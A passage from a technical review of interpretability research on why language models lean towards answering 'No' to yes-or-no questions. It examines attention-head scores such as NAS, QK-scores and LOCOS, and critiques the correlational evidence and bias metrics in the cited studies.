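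McDougall and colleagues found only weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models, but newer work has found heads with similar effects elsewhere. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified the head that did most to lower a wrongly repeated name in each of three small models:

| Model size | Average attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.93 | −6.2 |
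| 410 million parameters | 0.34 | −2.1 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.53 | −7.3 |

The head with the most attention did not have the largest effect, although logits in different models are not strictly comparable. In the larger Gemma 3 12B, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found five heads that help make the original answer less likely when a negation changes the question. Replacing their outputs with those from the question without the negation shifted the normalised gap between the original and new answers by 21%, compared with 2% for random sets of heads.

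A single head may both promote and suppress tokens. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied how models list several right answers to a question, such as the cities in a country, without repeating any. Attention to answers already given lowered their logits in later layers, and most heads contributed to both promotion and suppression. A head that copies "No" in one context may therefore not do so in another.

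### Routes through later heads

The formula for $\Delta$ covers only a head's direct effect on the logits. A head's output also enters the queries, keys and values of heads in later layers, and this indirect effect can be larger.

Suppose a later head gives 0.2 of its weight to each answer word, and each word again pushes towards itself by 2 per unit of weight. The head's net push is zero. An earlier head then adds something to the residual stream that raises the later head's attention score for "No" by one point. The later head's weights become about 0.40 for "No" and 0.15 for "Yes", so its net push becomes 0.51 towards "No". This raises P(No) from 0.50 to 0.63, even though the earlier head wrote nothing in the direction of either word.

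Lieberum and colleagues found a head of this type in layer 24 of Chinchilla. It attends to the text of the correct option and passes information to the queries of the "correct letter" heads. They called such heads "content gatherers". Most of this head's total effect came from its influence on the correct letter heads.

Attention to a word can also indirectly lower the chance that it becomes the answer. In the sentence about Mary and John, four heads in GPT-2 small give the second "John" an average attention weight of 0.51. Their output changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John", and this makes "Mary" more likely. Wang and colleagues found that the signal carried both the name's identity and its position, and that position mattered more. If yes or no prompts involve similar signals, changing the order of the answer words could change the answer through heads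 that don't copy either word.

A model may attend to some candidate answers without becoming more likely to choose them. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes a head that attends to every permitted answer in the prompt, including "unknown". Two later heads concentrate on the answer the model will give. The first head seems to collect the candidates, so the model need not prefer the ones that this head attends to most.

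### Competing copies

Several copying routes can be active at once and push towards different answers. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, using short texts about two people. For example, a text uses "he" for a technician and "she" for a customer, and the model has to fill in the pronoun in a final sentence about the technician.

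The researchers found that some heads retrieve the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, while others repeat a pronoun that appeared recently. To see what the heads contribute, they ablated them by setting their output at the last position to zero. In Qwen2.5 7B, ablating a single repeating head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90 on 50 test examples. Ablating 21 such heads also improved accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, although the printed accuracies (0.48 before and 0.76 after) don't match the printed gain of 0.40. In OLMo-2 1B, however, ablating 72 repeating heads lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44.

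Attention heads could compete in a similar way on yes or no questions. "No" comes second in "Yes or No", so heads that repeat recent words would make "No" more likely on every question, while other heads would support whichever answer the model has worked out. The pronoun results suggest that a single head could do the repeating in one model and dozens could do it in another.

Copying heads may remain active even when they no longer control the answer. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) followed heads through training and found some that favoured a copied answer and others that favoured the correct one. The copying heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion training tokens as after 168 billion, although the model had meanwhile shifted from the copied answer to the correct one. So a model that usually answers well can still contain heads that push towards "No" for no good reason, and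 their effect would show mainly when the other heads are weak.

The most direct evidence about the words "Yes" and "No" comes from *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), which examines how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. The researchers took the outputs of selected attention heads from a conversation where the first answer was "Yes" and inserted them into a conversation where the first answer was "No". In the smallest models they tested, ten selected heads were enough to reproduce the whole effect or more. Ten random heads reproduced at most a tenth of it.

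Removing those ten heads from the small models reversed the effect, so the remaining heads must have been pushing the other way. In models with around 70 billion parameters, the top ten heads accounted for only 28% to 40% of the effect. These experiments show that heads can use a "Yes" or "No" in the context to change a later answer, but that word was an answer the model had already given. An instruction that offers both words doesn't commit the model to either, and the same heads may respond to it differently.

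### When more attention to "No" means more "No" answers

For a single head, the softmax formula gives an exact condition. If $s_{\text{No}}$ is the attention score for "No", and the other scores and the values stay fixed, then

$$\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial s_{\text{No}}} = a_{\text{No}}\,(p_{\text{No}} - \Delta)$$

Raising the score therefore increases the head's push towards "No" exactly when $p_{\text{No}}$ is greater than its current push. In the toy example, the copying head meets this condition, since 2 is greater than 0.4, but the suppressing head does not, since −2 is less than −0.4.

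The head with the strong "Yes" value attends more to "No" than to "Yes" and contributes nothing to the lean, but it meets the condition, because 2 is greater than 0. Lowering its attention to "No" would make "Yes" more likely. An experiment can therefore reduce negative bias by reducing attention to "No" even if the unequal attention did not cause the bias.

The effect of extra attention also depends on where it comes from, because the weights sum to 1. In the original example, moving 0.1 of the weight to "No" adds 0.2 to the push if it comes from an attention sink and 0.4 if it comes from "Yes".

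The rest of the model can offset this push. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Kamath and colleagues found similar compensation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from copying a name from earlier in the prompt, they had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads from adjusting their attention.

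If a head's output predicts the answer, that is only weak evidence that the head influences the answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026), the outputs of some heads predicted the model's preference among the permitted answers with correlations of up to 0.97, but changing those outputs did not consistently have more effect than changing the outputs of random heads.

Even if attention to a word changes the logits, it may not change the answer. If the model always gives the more probable word, raising the logit of "No" by 0.4 relative to "Yes" changes only those answers where the logit of "Yes" was higher by less than 0.4.

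Answering "No" more often is a bias only if some of those answers are wrong. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the correct word and 0.1 to the other pushes by 0.4 in the right direction, which improves accuracy without creating a bias. If it gives "No" 0.3 and "Yes" 0.1 on every question, it creates a bias and doesn't improve accuracy. A head could also do some of each, for example by favouring "No" by the same amount when "No" is right and dividing its attention equally when "Yes" is right. Averaged over equal numbers of both kinds of question, this head would push by 0.2 towards "No", which is its contribution to the bias.

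## How can a head's preference for "No" over "Yes" be put into a number?

Yu and colleagues combine two quantities: how much attention a head gives to the two answer words together, and how unevenly it divides that attention between them. For head $h$ and prompt $x$, the negative attention score (NAS) is

$$\text{NAS}_x^{h} = \sum_{i=L_I}^{L_x} \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right)\,\log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

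Here $A_{i,\text{Yes}}$ and $A_{i,\text{No}}$ are the attention weights from position $i$ to "Yes" and "No" in the instruction. The sum runs from $L_I$, the last token of the instruction, to $L_x$, the last token of the prompt. In the example prompt, these are the full stop at position 13 and the colon at position 28, so the sum has 16 terms. The sum can't start before "No", because the causal mask makes the weight on "No" zero at earlier positions and the logarithm would have no finite value.

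The first factor, the combined weight, lies between 0 and 1 and gives a score near zero to heads that mostly attend to other tokens. The second factor is zero when the two weights are equal, positive when "No" has more weight and negative when "Yes" has more. By the softmax formula, it equals $s_{\text{No}} - s_{\text{Yes}}$, the attention score of "No" minus that of "Yes".

The table gives the contribution of a single position, using natural logarithms. The last column shows how much a head with these weights would push the logit difference towards "No" if it copied both words with the same strength as in the earlier toy example, a push of 2 per unit of weight.

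| Weight on "No" | Weight on "Yes" | Log ratio | NAS at this position | Push towards "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | −0.44 | −0.40 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 9.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Swapping the two weights flips the sign of NAS, and dividing both by 100 divides NAS by 100. When one weight is at most three times the other, NAS is within about 10% of twice their difference, so the logarithm has little practical effect.

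The logarithm matters a lot at extreme ratios. A head with 1% of its attention on "No" and almost none on "Yes" scores about as high as one with 15% on "No" and 10% on "Yes", although the difference between the two weights is five times as large in the second head. As the first head's weight on "Yes" shrinks, its combined weight settles at 0.01, but the logarithm of the ratio keeps growing. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 requires a gap of 9.2 between the attention scores before the softmax, which may be rare. But if the computer rounds the weight on "Yes" to zero, the head's score becomes infinite unless the program sets a minimum weight, and the choice of minimum then affects the result.

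### From one head to the whole model

The single-head NAS is a head's average score over a set of prompts. The model NAS is the sum of the single-head scores across all layers, and Yu and colleagues use it to approximate the whole model's bias.

Before any retraining, the model NAS in the main experiments ranged from 108 for Gemma on StrategyQA to 419 for Qwen on MuSiQue. These totals depend on the number of heads in the model. On StrategyQA, Llama 3 8B had a total of 161 across 1,024 heads and Gemma 7B had 108 across 448, so the average per head was higher in Gemma (0.24) than in Llama (0.16).

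A total near zero could mean that every head is balanced, or that strong preferences in both directions cancel. The total also doesn't measure what the heads do with the words they attend to. Suppose one head copies "No" and another suppresses it, and both have attention weights of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes". Together they add 0.88 to the model NAS at that position, but their effects cancel and the answer doesn't change.

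Model NAS can change a lot while the model's behaviour barely changes. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues retrained randomly chosen heads in Llama. Its model NAS on StrategyQA was then −508, while recall was 0.789 instead of 0.795.

### How Yu and colleagues select negative heads

A negative head should favour "No" consistently, whatever the question. To find such heads, Yu and colleagues use three steps:

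1. For each prompt, rank all heads by their NAS and list the top $k$.
2. Keep the heads that appear in at least 90% of these lists.
3. Rank the remaining heads by single-head NAS and take the top $N$.

For their analysis they set $k$ to 200 and $N$ to 100, and ran the selection separately on 500 prompts from each of StrategyQA, GSM8K and AR-LSAT. A head therefore had to be among the top 200 on at least 450 of the 500 prompts. To choose heads for retraining they used stricter values, $k = 100$ and $N = 30$, and different prompts, taken from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in its own words, and rewrote them so that the correct answer was always "Yes".

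The second step removes heads that follow the correct answer. A head that attends to "No" when "No" is right and to "Yes" when "Yes" is right would be listed for about half the prompts in a balanced set. The remaining heads should resemble the single letter heads in Chinchilla, which mostly attended to one fixed letter. Using only prompts where "Yes" is right also helps exclude heads that follow the correct answer, because their scores would then be negative.

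Between 74% and 80% of the top 100 heads were the same across the three test sets, depending on the model. Two random sets of 100 heads would share only about 10% in Llama and 22% in Gemma. Gemma had the highest overlap, but the test is also easier to pass in Gemma because the top 200 heads are nearly half of all its heads.

Yu and colleagues conclude that these "query-agnostic negative attention heads" are a common cause of the bias. The overlap supports the claim that the heads favour "No" regardless of the question, but it doesn't show that they cause the bias. Any ranking of heads also has a top 100, so even an unbiased model could have 100 heads that consistently favour "No" and another 100 that consistently favour "Yes". A matching list of the heads that most favour "Yes" would show whether the negative heads are stronger or more numerous.

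### Which positions and tokens count

Because NAS is a sum over positions, it tends to grow with prompt length. A head with weights of 0.30 and 0.10 at every position would score 7.0 on the example's 16 positions and 51 if the question were 100 tokens longer.

Real weights don't stay constant, however, because a longer prompt splits attention among more tokens. If all tokens receive equal attention, each weight is inversely proportional to the number of tokens so far, and the sum grows only with the logarithm of the length. If an attention sink takes most of the weight, additional tokens barely reduce the other weights, and the sum grows almost linearly.

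The published totals don't simply follow prompt length. Yu and colleagues' example question from GSM8K has 37 words, and their example from AR-LSAT has about 110. Yet the model NAS was lower on AR-LSAT than on GSM8K for three of the four models (178 versus 218 for Llama) and higher only for Qwen (318 versus 211). Differences between test sets are hard to interpret because they reflect both length and preference. Song and colleagues later divided the model NAS by the number of tokens, which makes prompts of different lengths easier to compare.

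All positions also count equally, although the model produces its answer only from the last one. Suppose that a head gives 0.15 to "No" and 0.05 to "Yes" at positions 13 to 27, but 0.10 to "No" and 0.30 to "Yes" at position 28. The first 15 positions add 3.30 and the last subtracts 0.44, so the head scores 2.86 and counts as favouring "No". But if it copies both words equally, it directly pushes the answer towards "Yes".

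The earlier positions are worth including in the score because later heads can carry information from them to the end of the prompt. How much each position matters depends on what those later heads read. A better score would take this into account, but it can't be worked out from the weights of a single head.

NAS also excludes attention to any token other than the two words. A model can store information about a candidate in a nearby token, such as the full stop after "No", and a later head can read it from there. In experiments with multiple-choice questions, described below, the punctuation and line break after an option were often more informative than its letter. A head could therefore pass on information about "No" and still have a NAS close to zero.

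### Does the score measure the word or its place?

In all three instructions that Yu and colleagues print, "Yes" comes before "No", as in "a clear Yes or No answer" and "either Yes or No". A high NAS may therefore mean that a head favours the word "No", or that it favours whichever word comes second.

Transformers often have heads that attend mainly to the previous token, whatever it is. At position 13 in the example, the previous token is "No", so such a head might have a weight of 0.90 on "No" and 0.001 on "Yes". This one position would then add 6.1 to its NAS. That is as much as a head with weights of 0.30 and 0.10 gets over 14 positions, and about 40 times the average total for a head in Llama on StrategyQA. The head would probably rank as strongly negative even though it has no preference between the words. If the instruction used "No or Yes" instead, the same head would score −6.1.

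The causal mask makes this problem worse for the selection of negative heads. The full stop comes before the question, so a head's attention weights at that position are identical for every question that follows the same instruction. Any preference there adds the same amount to the head's score on every prompt, which helps the head pass the 90% rule and appear in the lists for all three test sets. Some of the overlap between test sets could therefore come from the fixed wording of the instruction. Leaving out the first few positions would show how much, but Yu and colleagues don't report this test.

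A more complete remedy is to score every head with both "Yes or No" and "No or Yes". Half the sum of a head's two scores is its word term and half their difference is its position term, as with the lean in answers. The head that attends to the previous token would have a word term of zero and a position term of 6.1. A head that favours "No" in either place would have a positive word term and a position term near zero.

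The confound may also shift the zero point of the model NAS. All 20 totals that Yu and colleagues report for the original models are positive, including those for Gemma on the two mathematics sets, where it leaned towards "Yes". A tendency for many heads to favour the more recent word would explain this, though other explanations are possible. Until someone measures the score with "Yes" and "No" in both orders, a positive model NAS is not good evidence that a model's attention favours the word "No".

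### Matching queries with keys

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, developed two scores for the options in multiple-choice questions. Both use only the last position. The attention score is the attention weight from the last token to a token that represents the option. That token is usually the line break after the option's text, which worked better than the option's letter in most of their tests.

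Their other measure, the query-key score or QK-score, is the product of the last token's query and the key at that line break:

$$S(i) = q_{\text{last}} \cdot k_{i}$$

Unlike the ordinary attention score, the QK-score leaves out the positional encoding. Most current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their match depends partly on the distance between the tokens. The QK-score uses the vectors before this rotation. The option with the highest score counts as the head's choice.

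Tulchinskii and colleagues tried every head on 5% of the questions in each test set, then used the most accurate one on the rest. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the best ending for a short scene, a single head in Llama 3 8B was right 60.9% of the time, compared with 33.5% for the model's own answers. Across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the largest improvement was 49.8 percentage points, on a test about continuing a dialogue.

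These gains are partly due to some models handling the format badly. Every question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct and lowered the models' own accuracy. Larger models often gained little. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B answered 75.3% of questions correctly, while its best head scored 74.5%.

Tulchinskii and colleagues use the term select-and-copy heads for heads that select an option by its content and copy information about it to the output. The best ones were mostly in the middle layers and worked on several test sets. To test whether the models needed them, the researchers set the output of ten such heads to zero in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell close to guessing on most test sets, and sometimes below it. This is much stronger evidence that the heads matter than a high score alone, but it doesn't separate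 the effect of where a head attends from the effect of what it copies, because zeroing the output removes both.

The same researchers also found these heads without knowing the right answers. They multiply the average attention a head gives to the options by the share of questions on which it attends most to an option other than its usual favourite. A head that always favours the same option scores zero. Negative heads are selected for the opposite behaviour, favouring "No" every time. The best heads for answering questions should therefore largely differ from the best candidates for explaining a bias.

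A head can evidently respond to content and still have a fixed preference for certain options. In Llama 2 7B, one of the best select-and-copy heads favoured options A and D, while another favoured B and C. The preferences of two heads can therefore partly cancel out.

For yes or no questions, the difference between the QK-scores of "No" and "Yes" would be a useful measure alongside NAS. Leaving out the rotation should reduce the advantage of the more recent word, but it wouldn't remove the effect of position completely, because earlier layers can write information about position into the residual stream. The difference also doesn't measure how much attention the two words receive. In the first and third rows of the table at the start of this section, the gap between the attention scores is the same, but one head gives the words 100 times as much weight as the other head does. Because the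 model does use the rotation, the option with the highest QK-score doesn't always receive the most attention.

### Scoring what a head writes

Attention weights leave out the value vectors, so a natural improvement is to multiply each weight by the size of the vector it passes on. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020 in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. In the notation used above, value-weighted attention to token $j$ is the length of the vector that the head adds from it:

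$$\left\lVert a_j\, v_j\, W_O \right\rVert$$

Heads in BERT, an early language model from Google, often gave large weights to separator tokens whose vectors were so short that they contributed little. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's vector, after the head has converted it, corrects for this and could reverse a preference between the answer words. If a head gives a weight of 0.30 to "No" and 0.10 to "Yes", but the converted vector for "Yes" has length 5 and the one for "No" has length 1, then "Yes" contributes 0.5 and "No" only 0.3.

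However, a vector that raises the logit of "No" can be as long as one that lowers it, and a long vector may affect neither answer. Direct logit attribution solves this by measuring how far the head's output points towards an answer. For yes or no questions, it is the quantity $\Delta$ from the previous section, the sum of $a_j p_j$ over all tokens. In the toy example, the copying head scores 0.4 and the suppressing head scores −0.4, while both have an NAS of 0.44.

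Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, apply the idea to each token separately. They wanted to find the heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the answer has to be inferred. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes the name "Yuki", because the text connects the two. A score based only on whether the attended word matches the answer would miss this head.

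Their method, LOCOS, first calculates what each token contributes through a head to the logit of the right answer:

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(v_j W_O) \cdot w_{\text{answer}}$$

It then adds up the contributions from the passage containing the relevant fact and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. This cancels any boost the head gives the answer regardless of where it attends. The final score averages this difference over the steps at which the model produces a correct answer.

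Gema and colleagues tested the score by disabling the heads it ranked highest in six models. They replaced each head's queries with an average query, so that where the head attended no longer depended on the content of the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, disabling the top 50 heads reduced a measure of overlap with the right answer from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier attention-based method reduced it only to 0.292. Factual recall and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal, so the heads were not just generally important for producing text.

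A closer comparison kept the subtraction but replaced the contributions with plain attention weights. This is the best evidence on how much the value vectors add. Lower numbers mean that the score found heads that mattered more:

| Model and number of disabled heads | Heads chosen by LOCOS | Heads chosen by attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, 50 heads | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3 32B, 50 heads | 0.077 | 0.346 |
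| Gemma 3 27B, 20 heads | 0.369 | 0.118 |

LOCOS did better than attention weights in three of the six models and about equally well in two. In the sixth, Gemma 3 27B, attention weights did much better once the researchers disabled 20 or more heads. Correcting for the average effect of later layers closed most of the gap at 50 heads but made it harder to pick out the very top heads. Including the value vectors therefore makes a score more reliable across models, but the score doesn't always find more important heads.

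Copying "No" from an instruction is also an easier case than inferring "Yuki" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Gema and colleagues prove that matching attended words to the answer identifies the same heads as LOCOS under three conditions: the heads copy literally, their attention is concentrated on one token, and the vectors for different words are nearly at right angles. Attention weights may therefore work reasonably well for heads that copy the answer words. They still fail for heads that suppress words and for heads that copy "Yes" more strongly than "No".

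Direct logit attribution and LOCOS both treat a head's output as if it went straight to the logits, so they leave out its indirect effects through later heads and feed-forward blocks. The final rescaling of the residual stream introduces another error, although it hardly changes the ranking of heads within a single step.

These errors can be large. For two models, Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching. They transferred one head's activity from a prompt that contained the relevant fact to a prompt without it, and measured how much the answer shifted. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3 8B and three of the top ten in Gemma 3 12B were also among those chosen by LOCOS. Activation patching can also mislead, because other heads can compensate for a change to one. The disagreement shows that a high score is a poor guide to an individual head's effect, though it doesn't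 show which list is better.

With three changes, LOCOS could measure a head's preference between "Yes" and "No". The vector for the right answer would become the difference $w_{\text{No}} - w_{\text{Yes}}$, and the two answer words in the instruction would take the place of the relevant passage. The sum would also have to include prompts that the model gets wrong, since wrong "No" answers are what the score should explain. For a head at the last position, this would give

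$$a_{\text{No}}\,p_{\text{No}} + a_{\text{Yes}}\,p_{\text{Yes}} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_{\text{other } j} a_j\,p_j$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $p_j$ is again the push from token $j$ per unit of attention. If each answer word pushes towards itself equally strongly and the other tokens have no effect, this is proportional to the difference between the two attention weights. NAS then has the right sign at the last position. Using both orders of the answer words would still be necessary, because a head that copies whichever candidate comes last would also get a high score with "Yes or No".

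The table compares the scores when applied to "Yes" and "No":

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NAS | Combined attention to both words and the log ratio between them, at every position after the instruction | The effect on the answer, and whether the preference is for the word or its place |
| Last-position attention | Weights on the two words where the model answers | Earlier positions, the effect on the answer, and the difference between word and place |
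| QK-score | How well the last query matches each candidate's key, without the positional rotation | How much attention the candidates receive, and the effect on the answer |
| Value-weighted attention | Size of the vector that the head adds from each word | Whether that vector raises or lowers an answer |
| Direct logit attribution | Push of the head's whole output towards "No" or "Yes" | Which token the push comes from, and effects through later layers |
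| LOCOS, adapted to two answers | Push that comes from the two answer words, compared with other tokens | Effects through later layers, and the difference between word and place |

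## Do higher scores go with more "No" answers?

If attention to "No" in the instruction helps produce the answer "No", the two should rise and fall together. Yu and colleagues checked this on the same 1,500 prompts from StrategyQA, GSM8K and AR-LSAT that they used to analyse negative heads. For each prompt, they compared the model NAS with the model's negative confidence, which is its confidence in the answer "No". An appendix adds a regression that predicts model NAS from both the confidence in "No" and the confidence in "Yes". The last three columns come from this regression, and the p-values are corrected for testing several models.

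| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Coefficient of confidence in "No" | p-value | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.53 | 0.52 | −3.0 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 19.6 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.63 | 0.67 | 29.6 | below 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 126.0 | below 0.001 | 0.27 |

The simple correlations are positive in all four models. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the prompts, is about as high as the Pearson correlation, so a few extreme prompts can't explain the positive correlations. The squared Pearson correlation, which is the share of variation the two quantities have in common, is 13% for Mistral and 40% for Gemma.

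Yu and colleagues conclude that NAS is "an effective indicator of a model's negative bias". The correlations don't establish that, because confidence in "No" is often justified. Suppose a model never makes a mistake and "No" is the right answer half the time. Some of its heads attend to whichever word the model is about to give, so its model NAS averages 200 when it answers "No" and 150 when it answers "Yes", with a standard deviation of 50 in each group. The correlation between NAS and the answer is then 0.45, well within the range in the table, although the model has no bias.

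Attention can also push a model strongly towards "No" without its NAS correlating with its answers. If the model's heads give "No" the same extra attention on every prompt, its NAS is constant and can't correlate with anything.

The negative heads that Yu and colleagues found fit this second model better than the first, since largely the same heads favour "No" in all three test sets and on nearly every prompt. A preference that never changes can't explain why a language model is more confident in "No" on one prompt than on another. Either the strength of the preference varies from prompt to prompt, or the correlation comes from other heads that follow the answer. It would help to correlate scores with confidence in "No" using only the negative heads and only questions where "Yes" is right, but the paper doesn't report this test.

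### What the regression adds

In Llama, the link between NAS and confidence in "No" disappears once the regression includes confidence in "Yes". This doesn't count much against the hypothesis, because the two confidences are hard to separate in a regression. A model that must answer "Yes" or "No" gives most of its probability to these two words, so when one goes up the other goes down. Llama's regression still has an r² of 0.27, so NAS is related to the two confidences together. A high NAS in Llama may go more with low confidence in "Yes" than with high confidence in "No", but either would be a lean towards "No".

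Three of the r² values are lower than they should be. Adding a second variable to a regression can't reduce the share of variation it explains in the same data, but Mistral's r² of 0.06 is less than half the 0.13 that follows from its simple correlation. The values for Llama and Gemma are only slightly too low. The regression may have used different data, or r² may not mean quite the same thing in every row. At face value, the two confidences leave 62% to 94% of the variation in model NAS unexplained, and Yu and colleagues suggest looking for additional factors.

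One such factor is the test set. Qwen's model NAS averages 318 on AR-LSAT but only about 210 on the other two sets, and AR-LSAT is also where it answers "Yes" least often. Pooling the three sets therefore creates some correlation even if NAS and confidence are unrelated within each set. For Gemma, pooling pushes the correlation in the opposite direction, because its NAS is lowest on StrategyQA, where it mostly answers "No", and highest on GSM8K, where it mostly answers "Yes". Gemma still has the strongest correlation of the four, which suggests a real link within the test sets.

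### Comparing whole models and test sets

Model NAS poorly predicts how often a model answers "No". The shares of "Yes" answers below follow from the precision and recall that Yu and colleagues report. "Yes" was the right answer to about half the questions in every set.

| Model and test set | Model NAS | Share of "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, StrategyQA | 108 | 34% |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 160 | 77% |
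| Gemma, MATH | 185 | 73% |
| Gemma, MuSiQue | 260 | 32% |
| Mistral, MATH | 118 | 13% |
| Qwen, AR-LSAT | 318 | 11% |

Gemma answered "Yes" to about three quarters of the questions on GSM8K, although its score there is clearly positive, which should mean a lean towards "No". On MATH, Mistral had a much lower score than Gemma but answered "Yes" far less often. The number of heads doesn't explain this, because Gemma has fewer heads, so its average score per head is even further above Mistral's.

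Across the five test sets, all four models tend to answer "Yes" less often where their NAS is higher. The correlation is only −0.12 for Gemma and −0.16 for Mistral, compared with −0.53 for Llama and −0.61 for Qwen. Five points per model are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Raw NAS values are hard to compare across test sets, partly because NAS sums over positions, so longer questions add terms. NAS may also count a preference for the second candidate as a preference for "No". The questions themselves differ in ways that directly affect the answer. Long logic puzzles can have high NAS because they are long and get many "No" answers because they are hard, without either causing the other.

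### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Song and colleagues, two of whom also led the earlier study, studied when the bias appears. They sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer, and asked each question in two formats to separate a preference for the word "No" from a belief that the proposal is false. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o.

The researchers first tested what a model knew by letting it reason step by step without any supporting text. Three of their seven test sets (StrategyQA, BoolQ and PubMedQA) consist of yes or no questions. For these, the model chose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know", which avoided the words "Yes" and "No". The researchers shuffled the three options three times and kept a question only if the model chose the same answer each time. The other four sets (HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and TriviaQA)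 have short answers, so the model answered freely or replied "Unanswerable", and GPT-4o judged whether the answer was right.

This gave three groups of questions for each model: those for which it had the right answer, had a wrong one, or lacked the knowledge. The groups differ between models because Mistral may lack a fact that GPT-4o has.

The two test formats have the same content. For the question whether 1+1 equals 2, the yes or no format requires "Yes" or "No", while the multiple-choice format offers something like "1+1 equals 2" and "1+1 does not equal 2" as options. For each format, Song and colleagues subtract the accuracy on questions where "Yes" is right from the accuracy on questions where "No" is right:

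$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{No}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{Yes}}$$

If every reply is one of the two answers, this is the earlier measure of lean with the sign reversed, so positive values mean a lean towards "No". The leaning model from the invented example gets 96% of the "No" questions and 64% of the "Yes" questions right, so its $\Delta$ is 0.32. The negative bias score is half the difference between the two formats:

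$$\text{NBS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta_{\text{yes or no}} - \Delta_{\text{multiple choice}})$$

A model that rejects too much in both formats has a score near zero. The score is high only when a model rejects more in the format where it has to say "No".

The table gives averages over the seven test sets, calculated from the published values of $\Delta$:

| Model | Lean towards "No" in the yes or no format: known / wrong / absent | Negative bias score: known / wrong / absent |
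|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 / 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.19 / 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.15 / −0.06 / 0.06 | −0.08 / −0.05 / −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 / 0.07 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.21 |

Every model leans most towards "No" when it lacks the relevant knowledge. In that group, Qwen answers "No" to almost everything, and its accuracy is 83 percentage points higher on "No" questions than on "Yes" questions. Mistral's bias score is slightly negative in all three groups, but it also shifts towards "No" as its knowledge decreases.

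Song and colleagues emphasise that the bias score was positive in 85.7% of the 28 combinations of model and test set where knowledge was absent. That would be 24 combinations, but their results table shows 23 with a positive score. The score was also positive in 22 of the 28 combinations where the model knew the answer, so the two groups differ in the size of the score rather than in how often it is positive.

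They interpret the result as a shortcut, in which models that lack the knowledge to answer default to "No". Raising the logit of "No" by a fixed amount on every question would produce the same pattern, because it mostly affects answers where the model is undecided. Heads that attend to "No" equally on every question could do this without responding to missing knowledge. The result is therefore compatible with Yu and colleagues' hypothesis, but also with anything else that raises that logit by a fixed amount.

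### What the bias score mixes together

The negative bias score depends on the difference between a model's leans in two question formats, so it can be high even when the model barely leans towards "No". On HotpotQA questions that Llama could answer, its lean towards "No" was only 0.01 in the yes or no format. In the multiple-choice format it was −0.46, a strong preference for the option that corresponds to "Yes", so the bias score was 0.23. Almost all of that score comes from the multiple-choice format, which doesn't use the word "No", so the word is unlikely to explain it.

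The sorting also favours the multiple-choice format on the three sets of yes or no questions. For these sets, the models chose between a statement and its negation in both the sorting stage and the test, so a question entered the "known" group because the model had already chosen correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy in this group is therefore almost guaranteed to be high, which leaves little room for a lean. This problem doesn't affect the lean in the yes or no format, which is the better number to compare with attention.

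### Context, "I don't know" and reasoning

Song and colleagues then changed the prompt in three ways. They added a text containing the relevant facts, allowed the reply "Unanswerable", or asked the model to reason step by step before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Averaged over the four models, the negative bias score changed as follows:

| Prompt | Known | Wrong | Absent |
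|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| With relevant text | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| With "I don't know" option | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| With chain of thought | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Where the model had lacked the facts, supplying them removed about two thirds of the bias. Some bias remained, especially in the "wrong" and "absent" groups, perhaps because models don't always rely on a text over what they learned in training.

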